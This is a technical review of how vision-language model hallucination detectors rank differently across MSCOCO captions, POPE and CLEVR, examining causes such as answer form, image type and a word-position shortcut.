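Six differences between MSCOCO captions and CLEVR questions could explain a new order of detectors. The table lists them, with POPE in between.

| | MSCOCO captions | POPE | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | photographs | photographs, also from MSCOCO | computer renderings |
| What the model writes | a long description | an answer to a yes-or-no question | a short answer, such as "yes", "three" or "red" |
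| Possible errors | invented objects | objects wrongly affirmed or denied | wrong attributes, comparisons, existence or counts |
| Arrangement of objects | familiar combinations | familiar combinations | random |
| Source of the labels | annotators' object lists, matched to words | annotators' object lists | scene graph |
| Share wrong, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22% of object words | about 15% of answers | about 57% of answers |

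The caption figure comes from Lai and colleagues, and the CLEVR figure comes from the accuracy Wu and colleagues measured. The POPE figure is the average over its three settings in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

### Labels and error rates are weak suspects

Johnson and colleagues designed CLEVR to give every question exactly one defensible answer. Their software keeps objects from intersecting, leaves each at least partly visible, and keeps a margin between their centres in the picture, so that "left" is rarely ambiguous. One object counts as "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's viewing direction, projected onto the ground. The software also rejects a question such as "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, or if the scene has only one cube and the question doesn't need to mention the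 sphere.

CHAIR labels are much messier, but random labelling mistakes cannot reverse an order. Suppose that a share $a$ of the items labelled as hallucinations are really correct, that a share $b$ of those labelled correct are really hallucinations, and that the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - 50\% = (1-a-b)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 50\%)$$

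With $a$ = 10% and $b$ = 5%, true AUROCs of 80% and 70% become 75.5% and 67%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. Label errors can reverse the order only if they favour one detector. For example, CHAIR could mark "people" as hallucinated in a caption about an empty park, and a detector that looks for people in the patches would then get undeserved credit for flagging the word.

The share of wrong answers has no direct effect on AUROC either, though errors may be harder to detect when a model makes few of them. The remaining possible explanations for the change in ranking are the images, the form of the answer, the kind of error and which objects tend to appear together.

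### POPE as a control

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed POPE because caption scores seemed unstable. They asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same MSCOCO photographs. With the second wording, mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 to 99 words, and its share of hallucinated objects rose from 14.8% to 30.2%. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT also swapped ranks, though they were less than a percentage point apart both times. POPE avoids this instability by asking about one object at a time, with equal numbers of present and absent objects.

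For detectors, POPE works as a control because it keeps the MSCOCO photographs and the question of whether an object exists, but changes what the model writes. If only rendered images could change the detectors' ranking, the rankings on POPE and on the captions should agree about as well as the rankings on two sets of captions do.

The images, the questions and the errors don't change the order of the detectors. The table gives Kendall's tau for the seven detectors, calculated from the mean AUROCs of Lai and colleagues. The POPE scores are averages over its three ways of choosing absent objects, except in the last column, which compares two of those ways.

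| Model | MSCOCO captions and POPE | POPE and CLEVR | POPE, random and adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The median tau is 0.81 between captions on MSCOCO and captions on Objects365, but 0.43 between captions and POPE. Without InsLen, which ranks first on both captions and POPE, the second median falls to 0.20. So the order changes a good deal even when all the images are photographs.

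Some detectors change order by a wide margin between captions and POPE. On LLaVA-1.5, SVAR leads NLL by 8.8 points on captions but trails it by 12.6 on POPE. On Qwen3-VL, SVAR leads entropy by 9.1 points on captions but trails it by 12.1 on POPE. Entropy's score on Qwen3-VL rises slightly more from captions to POPE than from captions to CLEVR, so rendered scenes aren't needed to explain its rise on CLEVR.

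The form of the answer doesn't seem to fully explain how the detectors rank. If it did, POPE and CLEVR should give similar rankings, but they do so only on Qwen3-VL and hardly agree on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. The tau of 0.05 on LLaVA-1.5 is less informative, because most detectors are at chance on CLEVR with that model and four of the seven score between 51% and 55% on POPE.

The reversal of Internal Confidence and entropy is a better test, since it occurs between captions and CLEVR on all five models. Here is the lead of Internal Confidence over entropy, in points of AUROC:

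| Model | MSCOCO captions | POPE | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +10.2 | +1.8 | −10.2 |
| InstructBLIP | +13.8 | −2.7 | −13.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | +7.8 | +0.1 | −9.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | +6.3 | +3.0 | −12.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | +1.5 | −27.1 | −16.6 |

Changing the task while keeping the photographs shrinks the lead or turns it into a deficit on every model. On four of the five models, it falls by another 9 to 15 points on CLEVR. Yes-or-no questions seem to explain part of this reversal, and something else about CLEVR the rest. That could equally be the rendering, the wrong colours and counts, or answers other than "yes" and "no".

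POPE isn't a perfect control either. The model picks the objects it mentions in a caption, whereas in POPE they are picked for it. It can therefore deny an object that is there, an error that doesn't arise in captions scored by CHAIR. Lai and colleagues give no standard deviations for POPE, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller swaps are real.

The last column of the tau table compares results for the same photographs and form of question, with only the absent objects changed. Tau is still between 0.43 and 0.71, which is a reason not to read too much into the other columns. On LLaVA-1.5, replacing captions with questions changes the order no more than choosing different absent objects does. On LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, entropy and Contextual Lens have identical AUROCs and AUPRs for random objects, which looks like a copying error. They are treated as tied in the tau of 0.57.

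More careful arithmetic on these tables would not give an answer either, because three test sets cannot separate four causes, which may also interact. The seven detectors are not independent of one another, since InsLen contains GLSim's local similarity, which uses the same logit-lens readings of image patches as Internal Confidence. All five models are small and open.

### Objects in familiar company

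The choice of absent objects gives some evidence on one of the causes. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects that four models hallucinated on MSCOCO were among the dataset's ten most common. In pictures containing a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. POPE's adversarial questions exploit this by asking about absent objects that would suit the scene.

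GLSim's AUROC is 2.0 to 4.4 points lower on adversarial questions than on random ones with all five models, as one would expect from a detector that partly measures how well a word fits the whole scene. NLL's AUROC is 9.3 points higher on adversarial questions with LLaVA-1.5, where it overtakes GLSim, but about seven points lower with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. The tendency of certain objects to appear together can therefore affect detectors unequally.

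CLEVR removes this handicap because it combines objects at random, so no objects typically appear together. This should help GLSim, but its performance still falls to chance on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, so some other difference must outweigh the benefit.

### When the answer is "yes", "three" or "left"

Internal Confidence looks for the scored word in the image patches. For "dog" this makes sense, since a patch that shows part of a dog may well decode to "dog". But no patch looks like "yes". Nor does any single patch show "three", which is a property of a group of objects, or "left", which is a relation between two. (CLEVR never has "left" as an answer. Its relations are in the questions, so a model that mixes up left and right may end up giving the wrong colour.)

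Such words still get a score, but it may depend mostly on which word the model chose and hardly on whether the answer is right. This can push AUROC well below 50%. For example, a model might guess at every question in a test with equal numbers of colour and yes-or-no questions, getting one in eight of the colour questions right and half of the yes-or-no questions. If the detector finds every colour word somewhere in the patches and never finds "yes" or "no", it rates the colours as safe, although most of them are wrong, and its AUROC is 28%.

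LLaVA-1.5 seems to guess at much of CLEVR, where Internal Confidence falls to 41.72%. A milder version of the same effect would explain why that score is below chance rather than at chance. Nobody has published the breakdown by answer word that would test this.

The problem should affect other detectors to different degrees. GLSim's local similarity starts from the patches that best predict the word, so it has the same problem. Contextual Lens uses the word's hidden state, which for "yes" can contain some information from the question. SVAR measures attention to the image, which may be just as high before a wrong "yes" as before a right one. The word's position is also a clue in long captions, but not in one-word answers. NLL and entropy, by contrast, have a clear meaning for any answer.

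InsLen's two halves provide the best evidence that the form of the answer matters. When Lai and colleagues switched from captions to POPE, the patch-based half lost AUROC on all five models, with drops ranging from 5.9 points on mPLUG-Owl3 to 30.6 on InstructBLIP (83.1% to 52.5%). The instruction-based half changed by between −5.1 and +6.3 points. The photographs came from the same collection throughout, so the patches were no less informative about the objects in them.

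The instruction-based half holds up, perhaps because a model computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state of the last prompt token. InsLen reads the prompt tokens one layer before the end. If it includes the last one, its reading is close to the model's own probability for its answer, which doesn't need a patch that looks like "yes".

One detail in the POPE results makes this account less certain. If the model split all its probability between "yes" and "no" and picked the more likely one, NLL and entropy would both fall as the probability of the chosen answer rose from 50% to 100%. They would then rank all answers identically and have the same AUROC. But on Qwen3-VL, NLL has an AUROC of 55.19% and entropy 73.52%. The scores must therefore reflect something other than a lone "yes" or "no", such as a longer reply, other words with substantial probability, or a different scored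 token. Lai and colleagues refer to responses "containing" the word "Yes", which suggests that some replies were longer.

### Studies that change the images

Gao and colleagues came closest to changing only the image. They took photographs from POPE and AMBER, a benchmark that combines descriptions with yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. GPT-4V described each photograph, and GPT-3.5 corrected the description using human annotations. Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, then produced several candidate pictures. Gao and colleagues discarded those in which a segmentation tool found missing or extra objects, and kept the ones closest to the original photograph and its annotations. They could then ask the same questions about both versions.

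All five models tested on POPE were less accurate on the generated pictures than on the photographs, by 0.6 to 8.1 points, but their order was the same on both versions in each of POPE's three settings. Changing the absent objects did change the order. On both photographs and generated pictures, LLaVA-1.5 beat Qwen-VL with random objects and lost to it with adversarial ones.

On AMBER's overall score, only two models swapped places, and they were less than a point apart on both versions. Accuracy on relation questions was far less stable. Qwen-VL fell from 71.5% to 55.8% and from second place to fifth, while the first version of LLaVA rose from last to second. Tau for the six models is 0.20. The images might have caused this reordering, but the filter directly checked only which objects were present. If the generator moved a cup from the left of a plate to the right, the old answer became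 wrong.

Two other findings could matter for detectors even where the ranking of the models doesn't change. The models tended to answer "no" more often on generated pictures (on random POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" fell from 51% to 45%), which would affect any score that depends on the answer word. Hallucinated objects clustered near the beginning of descriptions of photographs but were spread more evenly through descriptions of generated pictures.

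*HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) compared results on unmatched real and generated images. Its evaluation set has 217 questions about photographs and 391 about Midjourney and Stable Diffusion images from online galleries. Many questions contain a false premise or ask for information that isn't in the picture. The models' accuracies on the two groups correlate at r = 0.97.

That figure is partly due to the wide range of model accuracy, from about 6% to almost 80%. Leaving out GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and using the human ratings of the untuned models gives r = 0.92 and a tau of about 0.86. The agreement is still strong, especially given that the two groups contain different questions.

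Later work has revised the conclusion about which kind of image is harder more than the conclusion about ranking. Most models did slightly better on the generated images in HaloQuest. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models did worse on synthetic scenes than on photographs of equal complexity, with a smaller gap for weaker models. It suggests that unusual backgrounds and object sizes, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, may be one reason. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models agreed less with human judgements on 50 photorealistic synthetic street scenes than on 50 photographs, but their ranking did not change.

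However, all of these studies rank models, and a stable order of models is weak evidence that the order of detectors is stable too. Every model could lose five points of accuracy on generated images and keep its rank, while the image patches stopped decoding to useful words. That would ruin Internal Confidence without affecting entropy.

*HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well detectors flag hallucinated words in six VLMs' answers to 750 questions about real images and 750 about AI-generated ones. Two AI models labelled the words, and people reviewed the disagreements. Detectors were scored by F1, which combines precision and recall at a fixed threshold. When 16 methods are ranked by their average F1 over five of the VLMs, tau between the rankings on real and AI-generated images is 0.82.

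As with InsLen, part of that agreement comes from methods whose scores are far apart. Entropy has an F1 of 26.5% on real images, and the best detector, a VLM trained for the task, has 70.0%. Changing the images is unlikely to reverse their order. Seven of the methods lie within 2.5 points of one another on real images, and among these tau is only 0.14. Differences that small may be mostly noise, so the low tau isn't evidence that the order really changes. Whenever two of the 16 methods swap places, their F1 scores differ by at most two points on both kinds of image.

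Shi and colleagues point out that the two groups also differ in their mix of questions. That difference would tend to lower the agreement between the rankings, so a tau of 0.82 is decent evidence that photorealistic generation does little to change the order of clearly separated detectors. But only NLL and entropy appear in both this comparison and the one on CLEVR. SVAR, GLSim and Internal Confidence, which moved the most in the CLEVR comparison, are missing from this one.

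The order of the detectors did change with the kind of question in the same data, even though the images came from one collection. On counting questions, OmniProbe, which reads hidden states, beats an untrained Qwen3.8-27B used as a detector, but it loses to Qwen on questions about colour and object recognition. These are categories of questions, not errors, since an answer to a counting question can also invent an object.

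This evidence does not transfer directly to CLEVR. A generator trained on photographs imitates their textures and lighting and tends to reproduce familiar combinations of objects, whereas a CLEVR scene contains a few plain solids in random positions. The evidence suggests that rankings are unlikely to change merely because images are synthetic, but it does not show whether CLEVR's particular look changes them.

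### An experiment that would separate the causes

To test whether the images change the order, researchers could take photographs in which people have checked the objects, colours, numbers and positions, and build a rendered copy of each with the same contents in the same places. They would ask the same models the same questions, in the same words, about both versions, and run all the detectors on the answers. For only the look of the image to differ, people would have to check the labels again on the copies, given what may have happened to the relations in AMBER.

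Each of the other causes needs one further change:

- **Form of the answer:** ask "Is the sofa red?", then "What colour is the sofa?", then for a description that mentions the sofa's colour.
- **Kind of error:** ask about existence, attributes, counts and relations, always as yes-or-no questions. *H-POPE* (2024) already extends POPE from objects to attributes in this way. Some of its questions use an attribute that is in the picture but belongs to a different object.
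- **Company:** exchange objects between the rendered scenes, so that a toaster stands on a beach, and leave the style of rendering alone.

A model won't make the same mistakes on a photograph and its copy, so a difference between the two AUROCs would partly reflect different errors. One remedy is to calculate AUROC for each type of error and average the results with the same weights for both versions. Another is to supply fixed true and false answers and score them as the model reads them. Shi and colleagues did this with a second dataset, giving all six VLMs the same answers. This keeps the items and labels identical, but it tests detectors on errors that the model might never have made. It would be sensible to use both remedies.

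The relevant measure is how much one detector's lead over another changes. On InstructBLIP, GLSim leads entropy by a wide margin on MSCOCO captions and by 3.6 points on POPE, but trails it on CLEVR. If GLSim kept its lead on captions of the rendered copies but lost it when the questions required a "yes" or "no", the cause would be the form of the answer. If it already lost its lead on those captions, the cause would be the images.

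Two partial versions would take less work. Gao and colleagues already have matched photographs and generated pictures for POPE, so someone could run the seven detectors on both without making new images. For CLEVR, someone could arrange real blocks to match its scene graphs, photograph them and ask the original questions.

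## Shortcuts that raise scores on photograph captions

Captions and CLEVR answers also differ in length. A VLM describes a photograph in several sentences, and the objects it invents tend to come late in the caption. A detector that gave late words higher scores would do well on captions without measuring anything about the image, but would be useless on one-word answers. If some detectors partly rely on word position, that could explain why their rank changes on CLEVR. Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested how much seven detectors depend on this shortcut.

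### A baseline that ignores the image

The seven detectors were NLL, entropy, Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS. PAS (Prelim Attention Score), a counterpart to SVAR, adds up the attention from a word to the caption before it, and a high sum suggests that the word is hallucinated. Six open VLMs each described the same 5,000 MSCOCO photographs. Chen and colleagues used CHAIR to label the objects in the captions, counting only the first mention of each. They tuned a detector's settings on 500 other photographs when the detector's original paper had not covered the model.

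They compared the detectors with a baseline that uses a word's position in the caption, counted in tokens. A second version divides that position by the caption's length. Neither uses the image or the word's meaning. For each model, the table gives the AUROC (in per cent) of both versions and of the best detector.

| VLM | Position | Position, divided by length | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
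| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.2 | 84.6 | 83.4 (PAS) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.0 (PAS) |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 (PAS) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.9 | 74.2 | 79.3 (SVAR) |
| InternVL2-8B | 77.0 | 77.8 | 81.0 (SVAR) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 72.2 | 72.7 | 80.2 (GLSim) |
| Average | 79.7 | 80.5 | 81.3 (SVAR) |

On average, position alone beats every detector except SVAR and PAS. On both LLaVA models, position divided by length beats all seven detectors. The detectors have a clearer lead on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, but the gap is not always wider on newer models. On Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, position averages 77.3%, while PAS, the best detector, averages 78.7%.

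CHAIR's labelling mistakes don't seem to be responsible. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to remove words that didn't refer to objects in the picture, such as the "phone" in "phone number". This removed 10% to 15% of the objects for three of the VLMs, but the detectors' relative performance stayed much the same.

### Why late words are more often wrong

*Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that models hallucinate more as the maximum response length rises from 128 to 1,024 tokens, with the errors concentrated towards the end of the response. It suggests limiting response length. A common explanation was that errors and uncertainty build up as the text grows.

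Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, argue that length itself is not the cause of these hallucinations. They tested three models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 500 MSCOCO images. In one experiment they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another they put two sentences describing the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response, and adding more descriptive sentences moved them earlier still.

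Their explanation is that a model tries to give a complete description without repeating itself. After mentioning the objects it recognises, it adds others that would suit the scene. A cropped image contains fewer recognisable objects, so the model runs out of them sooner. The experiments fit this account well, but they vary the model's image and text inputs and don't directly measure whether it is trying to be complete.

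Chen and colleagues suggest a related reason. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and small objects are harder to recognise. Under either explanation, later mentions are more often wrong because of the order in which models usually describe things, so a different order could remove the pattern.

### Why attention depends on position

Position must affect SVAR and PAS to some extent, because each head's attention weights add up to one and are shared among more tokens as the caption grows. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 576 image tokens, 24 prompt tokens and the caption so far. After 10 caption tokens, the image gets 576/610, or 94%. After 200, it gets 576/800, or 72%. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*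 (2024) points to the same dilution of image tokens as a response grows.

Word position can create a difference in attention to the image between correct and hallucinated words, even if attention has no other connection with truth. For example, suppose the image gets 30% of the attention at early words that are correct and 31% at early words that are hallucinated, and 20% and 21% at late words. That attention is slightly higher for hallucinated words at either position. But if 80% of the correct words and only 30% of the hallucinated ones come early, the averages are 28% for correct words and 24% for hallucinated ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

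In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) measured attention to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They averaged it over layers 5 to 18, the layers SVAR uses, but counted only the 20 image patches with the most attention. Correct words received more attention than hallucinated ones when all positions were pooled, but within most individual positions, hallucinated words received at least as much as correct ones.

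Repetition distorts the comparison too. A first mention draws more attention to the image than a repeat, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention largely disappeared. (Chen and colleagues score only first mentions, so repeats can't have affected their results in this way.)

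Position is still real evidence about a caption, provided that new captions resemble the ones used for testing. HaloProbe, the detector that Zohrabi and colleagues built, uses it openly. One classifier gives the probability $f$ that a word is correct, after training on data balanced so that position and repetition alone don't predict the answer. Another gives a probability $g$ from position and repetition only. The combined probability is

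$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

If $f$ is 60%, the result is 93% for an early word with $g$ = 90% and 60% for a late word with $g$ = 50%. Keeping $f$ and $g$ separate shows how much of a verdict comes from position, which a single SVAR score doesn't show.

### Removing or replacing the earlier sentences

Chen and colleagues found that the scores of Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS were strongly correlated with a word's position in the caption on LLaVA-1.5-13B (a rank correlation of at least 0.70). This alone doesn't show that the scores depend on position, since they could rise through a caption because late words are wrong more often. To test for dependence, they moved the same word to a different position.

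They took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and rescored them in two altered versions of the caption. In one version, they deleted all the complete sentences before the object's own sentence, which moves the word closer to the start of the caption but also removes what those sentences said. In the other, they replaced each earlier sentence with filler of similar length, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes the earlier content but keeps the word roughly where it was. If a detector depends only on position, its score should fall when the sentences are deleted and hardly change when filler replaces them.

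On LLaVA-1.5-13B, removal lowered the scores of all the white-box detectors except Internal Confidence, which uses only the image patches, so the caption text before the word can't affect it. Replacement reproduced only part of each fall, and Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to position. The share attributed to position was about 20% for Contextual Lens, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS.

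Removing the earlier text had the opposite effect on NLL, raising the score and making words look more suspicious, probably because a word is less predictable without its context. About 46% of the increase was due to position. Entropy responded more to content than to position.

These percentages are shares of an average change in score, so the 93% for SVAR doesn't mean that 93% of its AUROC comes from position. The filler also has a little content, since it mentions things like lighting and foreground elements. The dependence was weaker on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

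Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring what the detectors add in another experiment, where they trained logistic regressions to combine position with the detectors' scores. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone gave an AUPR of about 51%. Adding SVAR and PAS raised it only to 53%. Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim as well brought it to 61%, then Internal Confidence brought it to 66%, and NLL and entropy to 71%. SVAR and PAS therefore add almost nothing to position on this model, although PAS has the highest AUROC of the seven detectors. NLL and entropy add five points even after the other detectors are included, despite having the lowest AUROCs. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, however, SVAR and PAS improved substantially on position alone.

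### Grey images

Chen and colleagues also used a blank grey image to test which kinds of hallucination each detector catches. They gave the model its own caption with the grey image and checked whether it would still predict the hallucinated object at the same point in the caption. If it did, the error probably came from the text, so they classed it as language-based. They classed the rest as image-sensitive.

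On LLaVA-1.5-13B, every white-box detector beat NLL and entropy by 12 to 24 points of AUPR on language-based hallucinations. On image-sensitive hallucinations from the same model, however, NLL and entropy matched the best white-box detector and beat some of the others by up to 11 points. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, NLL and entropy beat all the white-box detectors on image-sensitive hallucinations.

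The classification probably exaggerates the weakness of NLL and entropy on language-based errors. A word that the model would choose even without the picture is likely to have a high probability with the picture too, which gives it a low hallucination score under NLL. The test therefore selects errors that NLL is likely to miss. Because a grey image is unusual input, it may also put some language-based errors in the other group, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the result matters for comparing benchmarks. White-box detectors can lead on MSCOCO because its captions contain many errors of the kind they catch best.

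In a separate test, they kept the original captions and labels but gave the detectors the grey image. A detector that depends on the picture should then drop to chance. NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence dropped to chance or close to it, and Contextual Lens and GLSim ended up only slightly above chance on every model except Gemma 4. But SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance on both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. On these models, SVAR worked almost as well with the grey image as with the original, even though it measures attention to the image.

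Whether SVAR uses the picture depends on the VLM it is paired with. It lost performance without the picture on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. It was less sensitive to the image on Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL, so newer models don't reliably make the detector rely more on the image. PAS also lost performance without the picture on InternVL2.

### Describing small objects first

If the shortcut works because models describe obvious objects first, reversing that order should stop it from working. Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest or least obvious objects before the prominent ones. To keep the comparison fair, they scored only objects that appeared in both the original and new captions.

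With the new prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, behind Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and GLSim, and position did no better than NLL and entropy. The photographs, the model and the scored objects were the same, so the change of prompt alone reordered the detectors. The effect was also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, and smaller on the other three models.

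The opposite instruction, to start with the most obvious objects, slightly strengthened the baseline of position divided by length, which then averaged 81.8%. The best detector, PAS, averaged 81.7%.

The strength of the shortcut also varies between collections of photographs. On Objects365, position averages only 66.0%, and it drops to 56.8% on Qwen3-VL. GLSim ranks first on Objects365 with an average of 71.4%, ahead of SVAR at 70.1% and PAS at 68.6%, both of which beat it on MSCOCO. This reversal would be expected if SVAR and PAS gained more from position on MSCOCO than GLSim did, but the two collections also differ in other ways.

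### Does the shortcut explain the order on CLEVR?

Chen and colleagues tested only captions of photographs. Applying their result to rendered scenes takes several steps of argument, some stronger than others.

1. **Some detectors gain from position on captions.** The evidence is good for SVAR on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and weaker on Qwen3-VL. Chen and colleagues did not test mPLUG-Owl3 or LLaVA-OneVision-1.5.
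2. **The gain requires long text.** If every answer is a single word, every scored word has the same position. All pairs are ties, and the position baseline gets exactly 50%.
3. **CLEVR answers are short.** The correct ones are, but Lai and colleagues do not report how long the models' replies were. If their length varied, it could act as a shortcut of its own.
4. **Detectors that depend on position should therefore fall furthest.** This doesn't strictly follow. A detector may combine position with real visual evidence, and when position stops varying, the visual evidence may be enough, or even easier to read. The other detectors may also lose something else on CLEVR.

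The results from Lai and colleagues allow a test of the last step. The table shows how many points of AUROC each detector gained or lost between MSCOCO and CLEVR, next to the share of its score change that Chen and colleagues attributed to position on LLaVA-1.5-13B. (The two studies' AUROCs often differ for the same detector and model, so changes within one study are safer to use than levels from both.)

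| Detector | Share due to position | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl3 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 93% | −23.2 | −15.5 | +0.4 | −21.9 | −2.4 | −12.5 |
| GLSim | 67% | −32.9 | −33.8 | +1.4 | +2.2 | −10.6 | −14.7 |
| Contextual Lens | 20% | −21.5 | −26.2 | +8.1 | −8.6 | −6.5 | −11.0 |
| Internal Confidence | none | −31.7 | −34.4 | −11.3 | −20.1 | −11.6 | −21.8 |
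| NLL | opposite effect | −14.6 | −29.0 | −1.8 | −0.4 | −5.9 | −10.3 |
| Entropy | opposite effect | −11.4 | −6.9 | +5.7 | −1.6 | +6.4 | −1.5 |

The results on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 give the shortcut explanation mixed support. SVAR drops from second place to last and ends up at chance, while NLL and entropy hardly change, which fits the explanation. But GLSim, which also depends heavily on position, gains two points. The SVAR result is also shaky because it rests on very few wrong answers, and Wu and colleagues later reported a much higher score.

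On the other four models, SVAR doesn't lose rank. It stays second on Qwen3-VL and mPLUG-Owl3, and third on LLaVA-1.5, where the order means little. On InstructBLIP it climbs from fifth to first. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the explanation, because InstructBLIP is one of the models on which SVAR hardly depended on the picture. SVAR loses 15.5 points there, which may well include its gain from position, but GLSim, Internal Confidence, Contextual Lens and NLL lose far more. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues tuned SVAR to layers 1 to 7 on InstructBLIP, while Lai and colleagues used layers 5 to 18.

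On Qwen3-VL, SVAR used information from the image even in captions, so it still had a useful signal when position stopped helping, and it scores 73.01% on CLEVR. However, it scores only 61.47% on POPE, where the expected answers are also short. Losing the position shortcut should hurt SVAR about equally on both benchmarks, so something else must account for the difference of more than 11 points.

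Internal Confidence is a stronger counterexample to the position-shortcut explanation than any single SVAR result. It doesn't depend on the word's position, yet its score falls from MSCOCO to CLEVR on all five models, and falls further than SVAR's on four of them. Internal Confidence and entropy also swap ranks between the two datasets more consistently than any other pair, and Internal Confidence losing a position shortcut can't explain that swap. A more likely reason is that Internal Confidence searches the image patches for the answer word.

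The shortcut can therefore explain at most part of the change in ranking. It probably inflates SVAR's lead over NLL and entropy on captions from some models, and short answers remove that advantage. A direct test would be to ask the same VLMs for long descriptions of CLEVR scenes and label the statements using the scene graphs. If SVAR did well on late errors there but its performance dropped when the prompt reversed the order of description, position would explain its performance on rendered scenes too.

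## What other studies show about dependence on the data

The evidence so far comes from a few research groups, small open models, and detectors that mostly score single words. *VLM-UQBench*, by Wang and colleagues, is broader. It tests uncertainty scores for whole answers from nine VLMs, including three closed Gemini models and an open model with 27 billion parameters, on both photographs and CLEVR scenes.

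### Two tasks that look alike

The photographs come from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took, each with a question they wanted answered. Five annotators had marked why people might disagree about the answer to each question. Wang and colleagues used these votes to form four sets of about 150 items, and three experts removed unclear cases:

- Clean items, with few votes for any problem.
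- Image items, where at least four annotators blamed a poor picture.
- Text items, where at least three called the question invalid or subjective.
- Cross-modal items, where all five found the question ambiguous, or all five found that the picture did not contain the answer. (Of the 122 different items, 113 belong here because of ambiguity.)

A score does well on VizWiz if it is higher for the Image, Text or Cross-modal items than for the Clean ones, whether or not the model answers correctly. The score should be high even when the model reads a blurred label correctly, and low even when it answers a Clean question wrongly. The task therefore tests how well a score detects doubtful inputs rather than hallucinations.

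The CLEVR task concerns only new wrong answers. Wang and colleagues damaged the picture (with blur, noise or black pixels, for example) or the question (with typos or swapped phrases). They then checked whether the uncertainty score had risen more for answers that changed from correct to wrong than for answers that stayed correct.

Nine of the scores also work for text. Four compare ten sampled answers to the same question: semantic entropy, lexical similarity (which measures shared wording), and DegMat and LUQ, which use a language model to judge whether the answers support or contradict one another. The other five need token probabilities, which the Gemini models do not provide. They include MSP, the negative log-probability of the whole answer, and P(True), which is based on the probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer.

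The two tasks can't be read as one ranking, because the order of the scores depends on what they are used to predict, even when the pictures are the same. On VizWiz's photographs, LUQ comes last or ties for last among the four sampling-based scores in 25 of the 27 combinations of VLM and source of uncertainty. On CLEVR's rendered scenes, the change in LUQ's score separates new errors best, with a median AUROC of 65%, against 60% to 62% for the other three. But if one uses the scores after the damage instead of the changes, DegMat comes first on CLEVR with 73%, and LUQ ties with semantic entropy at 72%.

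### The source of uncertainty and the model

Wang and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of the four sampling-based scores for each combination of VLM and VizWiz source, then calculated how much of the variation in the resulting 27 averages is explained by the source and how much by the model. The source explains 57% and the model 25%. For semantic entropy alone, the source explains 33% and the model 55%. The uncertainty ranges of the two shares overlap in both cases, so neither result is firm. Part of the model's share may also come from a difference in the formula, because semantic entropy weights each group of answers by its probability for open models but only counts the answers for Gemini.

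These percentages describe how high the AUROCs are, not how the scores rank. Which of the four sampling-based scores ranks first hardly depends on the source. Semantic entropy is first or tied for first in all 18 combinations of open VLM and source, and lexical similarity is first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of Gemini model and source. Cross-modal items are the hardest for semantic entropy on eight of the nine VLMs, but they are usually harder for the other scores too.

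The order is much less stable when scores that use the image join the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested five of these:

- VL-Uncertainty blurs the picture, rephrases the question and checks whether the answer stays the same.
- VAUQ hides the image tokens that get the most attention and measures how the entropy of the answer changes.
- Response SVAR applies SVAR's measure of attention to the whole answer.
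- The Dropout Decoding score measures how uncertain the model's readings of the image tokens are.
- BICR is a small trained network, described below.

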